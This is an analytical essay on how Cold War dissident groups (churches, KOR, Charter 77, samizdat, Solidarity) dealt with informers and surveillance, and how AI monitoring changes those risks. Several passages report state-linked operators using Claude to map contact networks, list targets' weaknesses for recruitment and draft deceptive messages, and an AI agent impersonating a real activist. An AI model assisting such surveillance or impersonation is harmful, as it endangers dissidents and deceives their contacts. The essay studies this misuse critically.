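The Chinese authorities seem to think that some religious meetings still escape their surveillance. In the first half of 2026, more than a dozen Chinese cities introduced measures to encourage or reward reports of illegal religious activity, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Wants Citizens to Report Illegal Religious Practice* (2026). Chengdu offers up to 800 yuan (about $120) for a verified tip. One prefecture in Yunnan lists 35 kinds of activity to report, including ceremonies in private homes. Officials might offer rewards partly to frighten people, but they would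 have less reason to pay for tips if the state's cameras and software could already find every prayer meeting.

AI monitoring threatens the cautious majority of people who attend church meetings more than it threatens known activists. The organisers in Leipzig assumed that the Stasi knew them. A teacher who sat at the back once a month could hope that the Stasi had not noticed, or that nobody would bother to record the visit. AI makes it easy to record every visit. Without the cautious majority a church can still exist, but it is less useful to an opposition looking for new members.

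A church can lose its privacy and still be independent if it keeps its own leaders. Zion gave up its hall rather than accept the cameras, and its pastors were still not chosen by the party. The state has responded mainly by arresting them, which creates diplomatic problems when other governments object. It released Jin on 4 July 2026 after talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but did not release his eight colleagues.

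Recruiting pastors would attract less attention than arresting them, and AI makes the preparation easier. Polish officers spent years collecting gossip about priests. The Chinese operator who used Claude to list religious leaders' weaknesses could do much of that work at a desk, and the leaders' messages and payments would reveal affairs and debts that an informer might never hear about. Somebody still has to approach each pastor, but the police could try many more of them.

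House churches also have no bishop who can move a compromised pastor to a small parish, as Polish bishops could, but this means that the party can't take over the whole network by winning over one bishop. The risk of infiltration also depends heavily on how well the members know each other. Polish police were most successful in the resettled territories, where priests and parishioners were strangers, and members of a church that has moved onto Zoom can be strangers too. If the church's small groups consist of old friends, they should be harder to infiltrate than an online service with 10,000 listeners.

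## Choosing whom to trust when informers are inside

Churches gave opponents of the regime a place to meet, but someone still had to decide whom to let in. A group could act openly under its members' real names, which left informers little to expose, or it could keep to a small circle of people who had known one another for years. Many groups did some of both.

### Names and addresses in print

In June 1976 Polish workers protested against a large rise in food prices, and the police beat and arrested many of them in Radom and Ursus. People from Warsaw's intelligentsia began taking money and legal help to the workers' families. That September, 14 people signed the founding statement of the Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials, KOR. Olaszek (2022) calls openness its fundamental principle. KOR printed its members' names and addresses under its documents. It cited a pre-war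 law that let such committees work in emergencies without permission or registration.

KOR's openness was unusual in Poland. *Kor and the transformation of political dissent in Poland* (1992) contrasts KOR with the country's long tradition of secret operations and insurrection. At a meeting the day before the decision, some intellectuals feared that an open committee would give the authorities an excuse for a crackdown, but the younger founders went ahead.

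KOR had good reasons to be open about its membership. The police already knew Jacek Kuroń, a two-time political prisoner, so printing his address mainly helped people who needed him. Radio Free Europe broadcast KOR's statements back into Poland, which made it harder to arrest a member quietly. Well-known writers and wartime resistance fighters gave younger members some protection. An informer could still report quarrels and plans, but the membership was already public. KOR hid only its printing, since the police could seize a press.

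Openness didn't make the work safe. Police followed KOR's activists, got them sacked and sometimes beat them. In one raid on Kuroń's flat they beat his wife, his son and two colleagues. One of the colleagues, Henryk Wujec, suffered permanent injuries to his face. In the spring of 1977 Stanisław Pyjas, who worked with KOR, died in circumstances that remain unexplained. When KOR organised protests, the authorities arrested many of its members but eventually decided against a trial.

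Charter 77 also published its members' names, but its founders prepared it in secret in late 1976, according to RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77*. They relied on private trust to collect signatures. According to instructions published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, each collector received an envelope containing the text and some signature cards, took it to particular people and had to bring everything back by 29 December.

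The first list had 242 signatories. According to *Signatures*, from the Prague samizdat library Libri prohibiti, the police eventually obtained 268 signature cards. They therefore knew of some signatories who lacked the publicity that was supposed to protect them.

Anyone could understand how to join Charter 77, but the risks of signing kept it small. The encyclopedia entry *Charter 77* notes that the group never won over large sections of the population, and that half of its more than 570 documents dealt with internal business and the repression of its own signatories.

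Once people were less afraid, publishing an address could attract far more of them, and a closed circle would have had no way to receive them. New Forum, an East German opposition group founded in September 1989, printed its founders' addresses on its leaflets. According to Dale's *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’*, 190 people came to the Berlin flat of one founder, Bärbel Bohley, in a single day. At another organiser's home, people queued on the stairs until as late as 2:30 in the morning.

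### How secrecy and openness failed

A few years before KOR, another Polish group had tried secrecy. Its founders were so careful that they gave it no name or formal structure, and the secret police named it "Ruch" ("Movement"). After about five years, one member, Sławomir Daszuta, informed on the others. In June 1970 the police arrested 24 people in the first sweep and caught more the next day in a trap at one leader's flat. *10 czerwca 1970 roku został zdekonspirowany „Ruch”*, published by the Instytut Pamięci Narodowej, Poland's state institute for the history of the period, reports that most of the accused received harsh sentences and the group ceased to exist.

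Ruch shows how much a secret group can lose through one person. Daszuta could give the police names, addresses and plans all at once, whereas a traitor in KOR had much less to reveal. Ruch isn't a clean test of secrecy, though, because it was about to set fire to a Lenin museum, and an open group with the same plan would hardly have lasted five years.

Closed circles also struggle to grow. Kuroń recalled in an interview that a close group tends to demand more and more of newcomers, even when it wants to open up. The authorities accused his circle of behaving like a mafia, and he admitted that the charge appealed to people who had trouble getting in.

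The independent trade union Solidarity had the opposite problem. It had ten million members, which no closed circle could have recruited, but its leaders and meeting places were publicly known. On the night of 12–13 December 1981 the government imposed martial law, and police surrounded the hotels where the leaders were staying after a meeting in Gdańsk. They interned almost everyone who had attended.

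Zbigniew Bujak, the activist from Ursus, escaped because a colleague had insisted on going home that night, and the two were waiting for a train when they saw the police. In *Konspira* (Lopinski, Moskit and Wilk 1990), he recalled that security officers' wives had come to his office in tears as early as 1980 to warn him about camps for 40,000 or 50,000 people, but it had never occurred to him that the government could impose martial law. So the union's openness was a smaller mistake than its failure to prepare hiding places. Bujak, one of the best-known people in the country, then stayed free for almost four and a half years, though another leader, Władysław Frasyniuk, stayed free for only ten months.

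### How friends recruited the Leipzig crowds

Most people who joined the protests of 1989 belonged to no opposition group, open or secret. To find out why they joined, the sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern used a representative survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, described in Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. According to a review, *Why did the East Germans rebel?*, the team conducted the survey in November and December 1990 and also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups.

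Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, tested several incentives to demonstrate between May and October 1989. Only political discontent, weighted by how much influence people thought they personally had, showed a major effect. Even a very discontented person would score low on this measure if they thought marching was pointless. The repression people expected made no difference. The incentives to take part were concentrated in networks of friends, while opposition groups did little to change what the wider population wanted or feared.

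The survey took place a year after the protests had succeeded, so people may have remembered less fear than they had felt, and some may have exaggerated their part. The result about friends seems less affected, since people had less reason to invent who had gone with them.

Dale accepts that the opposition groups did not directly bring most people to the decisive marches in Leipzig. He cites another survey, of just over 200 East Germans, in which 45 percent had demonstrated but only 5.5 percent belonged to one of the new political groups. But he adds that activists and radical pastors had spent years making St Nicholas Church a place for criticism. Elsewhere in the country, political groups organised most protests until October. On this view, friends persuaded one another to go to a gathering place that activists had created.

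This kind of recruitment is very hard to infiltrate. If 1 percent of the population had been informers, spread evenly, about 95 in 100 circles of five friends would have contained none. An informer in one of the others could have reported only that a few friends were thinking of walking into town on Monday.

### The Stasi's method of breaking groups

From the mid-1970s the Stasi increasingly used informers not just to report but to carry out what it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". East Germany had won diplomatic recognition and signed the Helsinki Accords, and it wanted to avoid embarrassing arrests. Mielke (1976), in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”*, told officers to act before opponents could do harm. According to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), published by the Brandenburg office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, the same directive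 told them to exploit differences between opponents until the group was divided, paralysed and isolated.

The ministry taught "operative psychology" at its own law school. A list of methods reproduced by Jena University Hospital includes anonymous letters, compromising photographs and planned failures at work. Officers also used families. Hertzberg's *Stasi tactics* describes officers warning parents that a daughter's activism would ruin her career.

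The most damaging rumour was often that somebody worked for the Stasi. In November 1976 officers in Jena arrested several members of a dissident circle but deliberately left another, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators then told the prisoners, or hinted, that he had testified against them. The state deported the prisoners to West Germany, where some of them discussed their suspicions publicly. The rumour did not disappear completely until the Stasi files opened.

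In 1983 the Stasi attacked a peace group in the Pankow district of Berlin by circulating doctored photographs suggesting that its pastor was having an affair. When she reported this to the police, they summoned her friends, relatives and even strangers for questioning, which spread the story further. The Stasi also sent many of its own staff to the group's public meetings to make the discussions too dull to attract visitors.

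Some of these campaigns failed because they were too obvious. For weeks, angry strangers arrived at the dissident Wolfgang Templin's home, each believing he had answered their small ad. He collected the cards he had supposedly sent and showed them to new visitors, who calmed down when they saw how many there were. After someone ordered deliveries of live chicks in his name, he told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the Stasi stopped.

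A Saxon official estimated in 2007 that these methods had done lasting harm to about 5,000 people. But by the Stasi's own account, they did not reduce the number of groups. In its report of 1 June 1989, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, the Stasi admitted that an equal number of new groups had replaced those that dissolved. In 1988 alone, activists founded eight peace circles and eight environmental groups. The Stasi also complained that 12 percent of active members and leaders had no legally recognised job. Threats to their careers probably meant little to them.

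### Two informers at the head of new parties

Wolfgang Schnur was a lawyer who defended conscientious objectors and dissidents and held office in the Protestant Church. He had also been a Stasi informer since 1964. Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* describes how Schnur told the singer Stephan Krawczyk, in custody in 1988, that his wife had been arrested too. Krawczyk broke down, and Schnur wept with him. Almost every night during that case, Schnur met his Stasi handler and passed on what his clients had told him in confidence.

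In 1989 Schnur helped to found Democratic Awakening, one of the new opposition parties, and that December he became its chairman. He hoped to lead the country after the free election of 18 March 1990. In January activists had received anonymous letters that correctly gave one of his code names and the Stasi unit he worked for, but they had no proof, and there had been so many false rumours that a true one was hard to recognise. Early in March a citizens' committee in Rostock confronted him with 31 folders it had found in the archives. He denied everything until a few days before the election, in which his party won 0.9 percent of the vote.

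Ibrahim Böhme co-founded the new East German Social Democratic Party and led its campaign. After Schnur's downfall, Böhme, a longtime informer himself, remarked that he had "helped many people". Böhme resigned in 1990 after being accused of informing, and the party expelled him in 1992, according to Willy Brandt Biography's *Böhme, Ibrahim*.

The movement succeeded even though the Stasi could hardly have placed its informers better. One reason is that political restraint kept the Stasi from acting on much of what it knew. On 21 September 1989, the Stasi included Schnur's information about the founding of Democratic Awakening in a report. But according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Bericht zur Gründung der Initiative "Demokratischer Aufbruch"*, the Stasi needed Erich Honecker's approval to crush such groups openly, and he hesitated.

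Informers also had to be useful to remain trusted. Schnur did defend the clients he was betraying, and this helped them. The Stasi generally did not tell informers about one another, according to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, so several informers in one group might all have worked hard to look committed. Nobody has measured how much such work by informers helped the opposition.

More importantly, the informers were close to the leaders, but the leaders did not control the crowds. The Stasi had counted about 2,500 active opponents in June. That October, more than half a million people joined protests in a single week, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Schnur could not have called them off, and by the time he became chairman, the Berlin Wall had been open for five weeks.

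Deep infiltration can still do harm. The police destroyed Ruch with one informer because they were free to arrest everyone he named. The Stasi knew the names of the roughly 60 people it considered the opposition's hard core, and could probably have arrested them in one night if Honecker had agreed.

### Mapping friendships and secret meetings

Schnur learned who trusted whom by spending years among dissidents. Phone and message records can reveal some of this much faster, without recordings of what anyone said. A program can link two people whenever one contacts the other, and give more weight to frequent or mutual contact. It can then look for clusters of people who mostly talk to one another, and for the few people who connect one cluster to another.

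But the number of names grows very quickly. If each of the Stasi's 60 leading opponents had 100 regular contacts, the first step would produce up to 6,000 people. Adding the contacts' own contacts could produce 600,000, or about one in 27 East Germans, many of them incidental contacts such as dentists and cousins. The Stasi could manage the first step by hand, using its card index of letters.

Language models can help sort the list by reading the messages and distinguishing a dissident's dentist from the friend who is hiding her papers. This would cost very little at the prices assumed earlier.

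Anthropic found that the operator in China who wrote to people in Syria without knowing Arabic was already doing something similar. The operator extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to match identities across platforms and map networks. Claude also picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, much the same weaknesses a case officer would have looked for.

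Records can also point to secret meetings, which the Malian platform is designed to infer. Phones gathered in one place are an obvious sign, and leaving them at home may not hide a meeting for long. If five friends each left their phone at home on one evening in ten, independently of one another, all five would do so on the same evening only once in 100,000 evenings. If the police checked a million such circles, about ten would do this by chance on any given evening, but almost none would do it again a week later. A circle that met every Thursday without phones would therefore stand out.

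A swimming club would too, and the police would still have to find out which was which. The friends could also confuse the software by leaving their phones at home on other evenings or giving them to relatives. Groups that vary their habits may escape notice, but varying them is somewhat inconvenient, and one forgetful member can spoil the effort.

### False contacts

The operator in China was interested in ethnic Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect to people who might have access to their units, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered some of these people money for information. Claude refused several requests, including one to create fake identities on a large scale. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts but gives no example of anyone who agreed to inform.

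In a second case, Anthropic linked an operation aimed at Iranians to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that opposes Iran's government. The operators had an AI agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. It read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were dealing with an AI-assisted account. The operators used almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

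This is more worrying for dissidents than a stranger offering money, because it exploits existing trust. A secret police force that seized an activist's phone could do the same to the activist's friends. It could also keep the account active after an arrest, so that nobody knew to hide.

Fake strangers are easier to produce in large numbers. The vendor that sorted social media users for Gulf clients had also prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently for later use. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines American police running hundreds of AI personas that earn admission to protest groups on Signal and Telegram. His scenario is hypothetical, but he is right that existing models could do much of what he describes.

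AI personas would be cheap to run. One that read and wrote 20,000 tokens a day would cost about $7 a year, at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Four thousand of them, slightly more than the number of informers the Stasi used to infiltrate suspect groups, would cost about $29,000 a year. But this comparison overstates what the software can do, because a persona cannot come to dinner or help carry a duplicating machine. None of these cases shows that AI contacts have broken up a group.

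### What meeting in person can still prove

The obvious defence is to trust only people one has met and to confirm anything important face to face. This should work well against cloned accounts, because two old friends can agree on a question that only they could answer, or wait until they next meet. Friendships like those Opp and Gern found in Leipzig, many of which presumably began at school or work, should therefore become more valuable.

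Meeting someone shows that they are real, but not that they are loyal. Schnur prayed and wept with his clients, and most of them believed him. AI can also help the police find a member with debts or a sick child, as it can with pastors, and so recruit someone the others have trusted for 20 years.

AI can also make rumours easier to fabricate. The Stasi needed staff to doctor the photographs of the Pankow pastor, but a model could now produce a false confession in a friend's voice. One of the Iranian users whom Anthropic banned had cloned the voices of three writers for propaganda. People may learn to ignore such material, but they may then ignore genuine warnings too, as happened with the letters about Schnur.

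Trust in new acquaintances will probably weaken more than trust in old friends. If a circle of ten admits only old friends, and every member brings in one a year, it will have 320 members after five years. Bohley received 190 visitors in one day and could not have checked them all, but she didn't need to, because New Forum had few secrets and wanted as many supporters as it could get.

That is a reason to operate openly even under AI monitoring. A person who doubts a message from a public committee can go to the printed address and ask. As in the churches, AI monitoring threatens visitors more than known leaders. It threatens printers most, because their work depends on staying unknown. An open group can survive AI monitoring only while the government is unwilling to arrest everyone on its list.

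## Copying and circulating forbidden texts

Most people who copied forbidden texts in the Soviet Union used typewriters rather than printing presses. They put carbon paper between several sheets of thin paper and hit the keys hard. According to The Moscow Times (2011), each typing produced five to ten copies, while John Crowfoot, who has collected English translations of dissident texts, told Journalism Is Not a Crime that it produced six. Typists gave the copies to friends, some of whom retyped the text for their own friends, so a book could reach hundreds of readers without anyone organising it. Readers sometimes edited a text before passing it on, according to Triple Canopy.

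### Why the police did not need to find every copy

Suppose each typing yields five copies and each copy has one reader. If one reader in five retypes the text, the five copies lead to one new typing and five more copies, so the number of new copies stays the same each round. If two in five retype it, that number doubles each round.

| Round | New copies if 1 reader in 10 retypes | If 1 in 5 retypes | If 2 in 5 retype |
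|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Three | 1.3 | 5 | 20 |
| Four | 0.6 | 5 | 40 |
| Five | 0.3 | 5 | 80 |
| Total | About 10 | 25 | 155 |

The police could have stopped the growth without finding any of the 155 copies, by frightening half of the people who would have retyped the text. If they had frightened three-quarters of them, the text would soon have disappeared. Seizing half the copies before anyone retyped them would also have stopped the growth, but the police would have had to search many flats.

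Lending made it harder to stop a text from circulating. If each typing produces five copies and five people read each copy, only one reader in 25 has to retype the text to keep circulation steady. Long texts were easier to stop because fewer people were willing to type them.

Estimates of samizdat's total readership differ enormously. Vladimir Bukovsky, a former Soviet political prisoner, wrote in *Judgement in Moscow* that its readers "certainly ran into the millions", while The American Conservative gives a figure of 200,000. Bukovsky also quotes a KGB report of January 1971 that counted about 300 people producing samizdat. If each of them had typed one text a month, with six copies and ten readers per copy, they would have supplied about 216,000 readings a year. The same keen readers would have done many of those readings, so even the lower estimate probably requires more typists than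 the KGB had found. The KGB quite likely did miss some, since someone who retyped one article at home left little for the police to notice.

The party also tried to reduce demand for samizdat. In 1971 it told officials to consider publishing some works that had not appeared since the 1920s, which might have given people less reason to type their own copies. Bukovsky thought this had no effect.

### How the KGB stopped a journal it could not keep stopped

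The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin that first appeared in Moscow in 1968, reported searches, trials and conditions in the camps. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya compiled the first issue and typed six copies.

The *Chronicle* received reports through the same chain of readers that circulated it. Its editors could not print an address, so they asked anyone with news to tell the person who had given them their copy, who would tell the previous person, and so on. *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1968) warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because others would take them for informers. An arrested reader could therefore name only a few people.

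The chain did little to protect the editors. A memorandum of 11 June 1968 in Bukovsky Archives' *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016) shows that the KGB had named Gorbanevskaya and two others as the people behind the new publication within six weeks of the date on its first issue. But the KGB did not arrest her until December 1969, when she was preparing the eleventh issue. Her friends finished the issue and added a report of her arrest.

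In 1972 the KGB had more success against the *Chronicle* by arresting two prominent dissidents, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, and threatening more arrests for every new issue. Both men later recanted. The editors might have accepted prison for themselves, but the KGB could arrest anyone it suspected of helping, including people who had worked only on old issues. They stopped publishing after issue 27, in October 1972. The next month the party leadership approved formal KGB "cautions" for "politically harmful" behaviour, according to A Chronicle of Current Events, the website that publishes the journal in English. A caution took little effort to issue and could discourage someone from retyping texts.

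The KGB then weakened its own threat by arresting Irina Belogorodskaya, who had sometimes helped with the typing, in January 1973, even though no new issue had appeared. The editors eventually decided to resume publication. In A Chronicle of Current Events' *To readers of the “Chronicle”, December 1972* (1972), a statement they held back until 1974, they argued that staying silent would help the KGB use a "tactic of hostages".

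On 7 May 1974 Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich gave three delayed issues of the *Chronicle* to foreign correspondents and signed a statement taking responsibility for distributing them. Like KOR in Poland two years later, they used their own names, partly to make it harder for the KGB to blame others. Kovalev was in custody by the end of the year and was later sentenced to seven years in labour camps and three in exile. The *Chronicle* continued until 1983, with more than 60 issues in all.

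Over time, issues of the samizdat journal *A Chronicle of Current Events* grew longer and took longer to appear. Issue 25 was dated 20 May 1972 and began to circulate about 19 June, according to Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972). Issue 63, dated 31 December 1981, did not appear in Moscow until March 1983 and ran to 230 pages. At six pages an hour, retyping it would have taken 38 hours, so probably far fewer readers made copies.

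The *Chronicle* ended after the KGB arrested its main editor, Yuri Shikhanovich, in November 1983. In *Lessons of unfreedom*, Marin and Skye (2026) interview an anonymous Russian researcher, almost 70, who links the journal's end to Yuri Andropov's time as Soviet leader. He recalls that the police had arrested dissidents selectively before Andropov, but imprisoned many at once under him. The KGB had known some of the people involved from the start, so the change in policy probably mattered more than any improvement in surveillance.

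### Polish presses and Romanian typewriters

Poland's underground publishers printed enough copies that they did not depend on readers to make more. NOWA, the best-known of them, started in 1977. It printed books and journals on duplicators and other simple presses, often in runs of several thousand. A run of 5,000 produced about as many copies as ten rounds of doubling from a single typewriter.

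Printing in bulk gave the police other things to look for. A run of 5,000 copies of a 200-page book, with four small pages on each sheet of office paper, needs 250,000 sheets, which weigh about 1.25 tonnes. Someone had to buy or steal the paper, carry it to a flat without alarming the neighbours, and carry the books out. Printers often kept their work separate from editing and distribution so that one arrest would not expose everyone.

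The researcher in Marin and Skye's interview visited Poland under martial law, where a journalist gave him a large collection of underground publications. He remembers them as the work of "excellent printing houses" and thinks the movement had become too large to control. He may remember the quality as better than it was, since much of what Polish duplicators produced was smudged and hard to read, but underground publishing in the Soviet Union never matched the quantity.

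A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required everyone to register their typewriters with the police, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Police kept a sample of each machine's type to compare with any leaflets they found. Owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, according to Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). Câmpeanu (1986), in *Birth and Death in Romania*, describes yearly inspections to check that nobody had tampered with the keys, while Sighet Memorial's *Typewriters* says they took place twice a year. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe, an émigré journal hostile to the regime, reported in *Typewriters Declared “Deadly Weapons”* (1983) that the police also confiscated the typewriters of people they considered enemies.

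Samizdat stayed weaker in Romania than in most of the bloc. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to a political police force harsher than any other in the region, which used typewriter registration as one of its tools. It is hard to say how much the 1983 registration decree added. Soviet institutes also kept type samples from their typewriters and sealed the machines before holidays, but samizdat flourished there because people obtained their own. Romania's decree covered private typewriters too, but samizdat was already weak there before it was issued.

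Registering typewriters could deter copying even if the police rarely compared type samples, because owners who believed they could trace a page to its machine had good reason not to retype a forbidden text.

### Radio, smuggled books and Western money

Foreign radio could spread a text without retyping. Travellers and diplomats carried typescripts to the West, where émigré journals printed them and stations such as Radio Liberty read them out in Russian. On 15 May 1974, eight days after the press conference in Moscow, Radio Liberty broadcast a programme about the three delayed issues of the *Chronicle*, according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Обзор самиздата / Хроника текущих событий, номер 28, 29, 30* (1974). By 1960 Soviet factories had made enough shortwave radios for 20 million households, according to The American Conservative, although the state jammed many foreign broadcasts. If 1 percent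 of those households had tuned in, one broadcast would have reached 200,000 homes.

Young people seem to have listened to foreign radio often. A 1976 KGB report, quoted in Bukovsky Archives, cites a Soviet research institute's survey in which about 80 percent of students and 90 percent of older school pupils in Moscow said they listened to foreign stations at least occasionally. About a third of students did so every week. The KGB had a motive to choose high figures because it was trying to blame the West for dissent among the young, but respondents also had a motive to hide what they listened to. Some students admitted taping broadcasts or typing them out, so a text that people had stopped copying in one city could start circulating again in another.

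Western governments paid for much of this. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty until the early 1970s, after which the US Congress funded them openly. The CIA also ran a programme that sent about ten million books and magazines to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union between the 1950s and 1991, by post and with travellers.

In the 1980s the CIA used intermediaries to send money and printing equipment to the Polish opposition. Most published estimates put the cost at around $20 million or less. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, gave money openly, and Western trade unions, Polish émigrés and private volunteers also contributed. Many of the Poles who used the equipment could not have known who had paid for it.

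This aid helped Polish publishing grow, but NOWA had already been printing for about five years when the CIA's Polish programme began. Aid was probably more important for presses than for typed samizdat, since a Soviet reader could copy an article on a typewriter and did not need a duplicator from Sweden.

### Shredded books in Russia

Russia still has private publishers and bookshops, but the state has made them afraid to handle many books. The largest bookshop chain, Chitai-Gorod–Bukvoed, has spent about 100 million rubles ($1.2 million) in recent years removing and destroying books that break the censorship laws, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Bookseller Chitai-Gorod Spent Millions Destroying Banned Books, CEO Says* (2026). Meduza's *Russia’s largest bookstore chain says it has spent millions of rubles* (2026) adds that the chain shreds them on camera. In September 2026 the publisher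 Individuum announced it was closing after prosecutors charged its senior managers with LGBTQ+ "extremism", according to The Moscow Times' *Book Publisher Individuum Shuts Down After LGBTQ+ ‘Extremism’ Trials* (2026).

Sellers often can't tell which books are risky to stock. Russia bans many foreign organisations as "undesirable", and the bans apply even to books they supported years earlier. Carnegie Endowment's *Kremlin’s Wartime Censorship Could Prove Fatal for Russia’s Beleaguered Book Industry* (2026) describes a St Petersburg university fined because its library held monographs from the 1990s that American foundations had supported. Two independent bookshops paid fines for stocking a Belarusian activist's book from 2013. A report by a government ministry and the owner of Russia's biggest publisher suggested that libraries could lose up to 15 percent of their books if they followed the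 law to the letter, and some municipal libraries up to 70 percent. Many of these books are probably Russian classics that Western donors helped to buy.

In 2025 the number of titles published in Russia fell by 11 percent and total print runs by 26 percent. Rising prices and taxes explain part of the fall, so it doesn't measure censorship alone. But a few frightening prosecutions can persuade many publishers and shops to avoid a text without a censor having to read it, just as the KGB could deter many retypers by prosecuting a few.

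Punishments are harsher now than in Soviet times. The researcher whom Marin and Skye interviewed in 2023 once received a suspended sentence for distributing "anti-Soviet" literature. He had not heard of any suspended sentences for similar offences today, only prison terms of eight to ten years and sometimes twenty. Yet he thought getting around restrictions had become far easier than in Soviet times. Both could be true, since a person can still be imprisoned for copying a file that took only a second to copy.

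### Filters that can read a new version

Since that interview, the Russian state has taken more control of the channels people use to share texts. Russians already had to show identification to buy a SIM card. In August 2025 the authorities began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September new phones had to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. Russians can now be fined for deliberately searching for material on the official list of "extremist" texts. Regional shutdowns of mobile internet became common that year, and officials usually gave Ukrainian drones as the reason.

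A government that controls an app can block a text as someone uploads it. The simplest filters calculate a short code from each file and compare it with the codes of banned files. Changing one word changes the code, so a reader who edited a text before passing it on, as some samizdat readers did, would evade the filter by accident. Other systems compare the meaning of passages, and a language model can detect a forbidden argument in an essay that shares no sentences with the banned text. The model may also flag an essay that attacks the argument, but many censors would accept that mistake.

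If someone forwards a text to a group of 50 people, only one reader in 50 has to forward it to another group of the same size to keep circulation steady. Frightening enough people to stop it would be very difficult. But if a filter blocks nine out of ten deliveries, only five copies get through, and one reader in five has to forward the text, the same proportion as with carbon paper. If the filter blocks 99 out of 100, the text stops circulating even if every reader forwards it.

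Filters work less well on sudden news. If a video is posted to a group of 50 and a tenth of its viewers in each round forward it to new groups of 50, it reaches 1,550 people in three rounds, which might take only minutes. If censors delete it the next morning, those people have already seen it. This speed helps a protest more than an underground journal, which has to keep reaching its readers for years.

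End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message, keeps the company's filters from reading it on the way. This is one reason for governments to push people towards state-controlled apps. Encryption doesn't help when an informer is in the group or a police officer has the phone. It also may not protect against people nearby. The researcher describes a metro passenger who saw a Ukrainian flag on another passenger's phone and reported it, which led to an arrest.

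Digital copies are also much easier to trace. To follow a samizdat text back through five readers, the police needed each reader to name the previous one. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, the police would have reached the source in one attempt out of 32. If an app records forwarding, one search can reveal the whole chain, so a person who forwarded a single article is as easy to find as the editor. AI monitoring can then rank everyone in the chain.

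### Paper, memory cards and nearby phones

Some people have gone back to paper. In 2022 a Russian group, the Feminist Anti-War Resistance, began to publish *Zhenskaya Pravda*, a newspaper that readers could print at home and leave in letterboxes. A printed page leaves no record of who has read it, and no filter can delete it. But many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number. These can help police trace a page to a printer, much as Romania's type samples helped them trace one to a typewriter, but without the owner having to visit a police station. Old black-and-white printers are safer because they don't print these dots.

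Old books are a larger supply of printed texts. Russians have unusually big home libraries, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that more of them are rereading what they own or visiting public libraries, where visits rose by a record 7.5 percent in 2025. The main reason is that new books cost too much, so this is poor evidence of dissent. But because home libraries are so big, many books now disappearing from shops remain on private shelves, and the police would have to search for them flat by flat.

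Publishing abroad has returned too. The exiled news outlet Meduza has published more than 30 books in Russian in three years. A one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail could hold about a million such books at one megabyte each, so one traveller can now carry more text than the Polish underground ever printed.

People can also copy files without the internet. In Cuba, couriers deliver *El Paquete*, a weekly collection of films, television programmes and magazines, on hard drives. It reaches a very large audience, but its distributors mostly leave out politics, which is probably why the government tolerates it.

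In October 2022, passengers in China spread the slogans from the Sitong Bridge banners using AirDrop, which avoided online filters by sending files directly between nearby Apple phones. The following month Apple changed the feature in China so that phones would accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. In January 2024 the Beijing authorities announced that a forensic institute had recovered senders' phone numbers and email addresses from records left on a recipient's phone.

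These examples suggest that the difficulty of copying is no longer the main obstacle, though they don't show how much forbidden text now circulates offline. The ease of copying outweighs the risk of being traced where people can use channels the state does not control, or where the state rarely punishes ordinary readers. In a country that filters the main apps and imprisons people for forwarding an article, a digital text may spread less well than a typed one did in 1970.

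A dissident journal could still reach its readers on memory cards that pass from friend to friend. News could travel back to the editors through the same chain of friends, as it did for the *Chronicle*, but it might take weeks. An encrypted message would take seconds, but could leave a record of who had contacted whom.

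## Organising workers: Solidarity and the unions that failed

A trade union could stop work at a shipyard, which a parish or an underground journal could not do, however much it changed what people thought. The party-state owned nearly every large workplace, so a strike cost it money from the first day, and it could not quickly replace thousands of welders or miners. Organisers in factories could also reach workers who already gathered every day and had a lawful reason to be there.

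Organising an independent union was dangerous because a worker who handed out leaflets was defying the only employer in the country. Between 1978 and 1980 people founded independent unions in the Soviet Union, Romania and Poland, but only the Polish one grew large enough to make the government negotiate.

### What Polish strikers learned from 1970 and 1976

Just before Christmas 1970, the Polish government raised food prices. Workers in the Baltic ports marched in protest, and soldiers and police shot at them. Europeana puts the number of dead at 41. When workers protested against another price rise in June 1976, the government backed down within a day, but managers then sacked many of the protesters. Workers had learned that they risked being shot if they marched, and that a government could give way on prices and punish them later.

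In July 1980, after another price rise, workers at a helicopter factory in Świdnik stopped work but stayed off the streets. They won a written agreement from local party officials.

The Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk followed in August. On the 7th, its managers sacked Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and opposition activist who had worked there for 30 years and was months from retirement. According to the European Solidarity Centre, a museum in Gdańsk, the activist Bogdan Borusewicz planned a strike in her defence and three young workers started it on 14 August. Leaflets passed from hand to hand as the morning shift arrived, and the organisers made sure nobody marched out of the shipyard.

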